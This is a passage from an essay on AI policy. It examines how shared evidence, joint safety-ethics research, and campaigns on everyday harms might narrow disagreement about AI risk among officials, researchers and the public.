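The Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration is still the closest test on AI risk itself, and eight weeks of argument barely changed anyone's estimate. The difference may lie in who took part. Randomly selected voters often hold their policy opinions loosely, while the forecasters and AI experts had firm views. If so, discussion would change the views of legislators who are new to AI more than those of researchers who have argued about it for years.

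### Access to the same evidence

Giving outsiders more evidence about AI models addresses the first step, in which groups see different information. Governments require some of this disclosure, but the results mostly reach officials.

| Measure | Required by law? | Who sees the results? |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of serious incidents | Yes, in California and the EU | Officials; the Californian public gets a yearly summary that does not name companies |
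| Outside testing before release | Not under California's SB 53 or US federal law | The testers and the company, and anyone else only if they publish |
| Independent technical staff for Congress | No; Congress decides how many to fund | Members of Congress and their staff, and the public if they publish |

Confidential incident reports can bring officials' assessments of AI risk closer to those of companies without changing the views of activists and users, who cannot read them. An official who has read a report may then seem complacent or alarmist to people who have not. Publishing more of each report would reduce this problem and create common knowledge, but companies might describe incidents less frankly if rivals could read the details.

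Outside testing arrangements are still changing in the United States, where the White House's deadline for hiring safety auditors is the end of December. The EU can intervene only after a model is released. Testers' access also limits how much testing can help. AISI, for example, could see only part of Astra's reasoning.

Legislators also need people who can interpret what they receive. The Office of Technology Assessment once did this for Congress, producing about 750 reports between 1972 and the mid-1990s. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* explains that committee heads requested a report, and a politically balanced board of a dozen legislators had to approve it. The committee received the full version, and every member of Congress could read a summary. Both parties therefore had the same account of a technology, from a source they both supervised.

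Republicans abolished the office as part of a push for smaller government. Since 2019 a team in Congress's auditing agency, the Government Accountability Office, has done similar work and grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Transformer that the team was "better than nothing" but not an equivalent replacement. Fellowships also place technologists in congressional offices, though critics say these programs too often have ties to the technology industry. When Congress lacks independent advice, briefings by AI companies take its place.

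A revived office might cost around $100 million a year, according to Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank. Meta and Google together spent $42.5 million last year on lobbying on all issues, including AI. It is uncertain whether the old office brought the parties' views closer, because Transformer's account describes its output but not its effect on opinion. Germany would be a useful comparison because its parliament kept a similar office, which published a study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT's release.

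People with access to the same evidence may still estimate the risk very differently, as the adversarial collaboration suggested. Shared access to evidence is more likely to help them agree on what a model did than on what its behavior implies for the next 50 years.

### Research on shared problems

Safety and ethics researchers could also produce some of the evidence together. Roytburg and Miller propose three ways of doing so:

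- Shared benchmarks would test a model for both communities' concerns at once. To pass, it might have to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards and also treat different groups of people fairly.
- Joint conference tracks would require technical and social scientists to write papers together, and reviewers from both sides would judge them.
- Combined methods would put one field's tools to work on the other's problems. Techniques for looking inside a model could help auditors find the source of a bias, while ethics researchers' experience of involving the public could help safety researchers decide which human values a system should follow.

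The shared benchmark is the easiest to try, but combining the results into one score would require someone to decide how to weigh security against fairness. Publishing the scores separately would at least let each community see the other's results without hiding that trade-off.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh are more cautious. They want researchers to share problems and do not assume that the communities or their worldviews can or should merge, partly because independent lines of research are valuable. They identify five subjects for joint work:

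- what safety evaluations can and cannot establish;
- how one safeguard affects another;
- how to govern open models;
- whether AI systems that are safe individually are also safe in large numbers;
- how public oversight could restrain a race between developers.

The second subject shows why some problems need both fields. Methods for reducing toxic language can make a model more biased against marginalised groups, so a team that measured only toxicity could record an improvement while making the bias worse. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found only six papers on the fourth subject among the 163 that addressed both fields' concerns or confronted the other field.

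The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) provides a venue for such work. It held its first conference in Paris in February 2025 and published Roytburg and Miller's paper in its proceedings in July 2026. However, Roytburg and Miller point out that IASEAI's call for submissions still tended to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. Two communities can attend the same three-day conference but go to different sessions, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh would class as compartmentalised coexistence.

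Neither pair of researchers tested whether working together changes what people believe about the risks. A simple test would be to randomly assign some willing researchers to joint projects, then ask both them and the willing researchers who weren't assigned to estimate several AI risks a year later. Existing collaborations across the divide are weak evidence, because the researchers in them were probably more open to the other side from the start.

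### Campaigning on everyday harms

Some campaigners would rather talk about harms people already recognise than try to persuade the public that AI could cause a catastrophe. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to care about dangers unlike anything in their own lives. A parent can easily imagine a child becoming attached to a chatbot, but not a takeover by superintelligent machines.

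A survey in October 2025 tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Respondents repeatedly saw four messages at a time and picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst.

The test measured which messages people preferred, not how many people each message would persuade. Respondents had to choose a best and a worst even if none of the four would have moved them to act. Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about a theme, and one unusual message lowered the average for mental health. Trippenbach and colleagues work for advocacy and communications groups, which have an interest in the question. Coxon's resignation thread has since shown that a warning about extinction can attract enormous attention and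 a response from both parties, although the thread barely moved the polls.

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that worries about everyday harms can produce rules that also reduce larger risks. Public anger over suicides linked to chatbots, for example, could lead to compulsory testing before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. A regulator with those powers could use them to look for dangerous capabilities too. They compare this with environmental policy, where separate concerns about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into one agenda.

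This approach can win support without producing a shared assessment. A parent who backs testing to protect children may still think that extinction is science fiction. That may not matter for a single rule, since people can support it for different reasons, but it matters once the coalition has to choose between versions of the rule. Parents might be satisfied with age checks, which would do nothing about loss of control, and Trippenbach and colleagues admit that campaigns could stall at shallow measures like these.

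The approach could also increase distrust. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that people can use the other community's concerns as cover without changing their own priorities. Ethics researchers who have worked on everyday harms for years might suspect this of a safety group that suddenly takes an interest in jobs and children, especially if they learned that the group had chosen those subjects because they tested well. Campaigners could reduce that risk by saying openly that they worry about both kinds of harm, and by continuing to support measures against everyday harms even when those measures do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.
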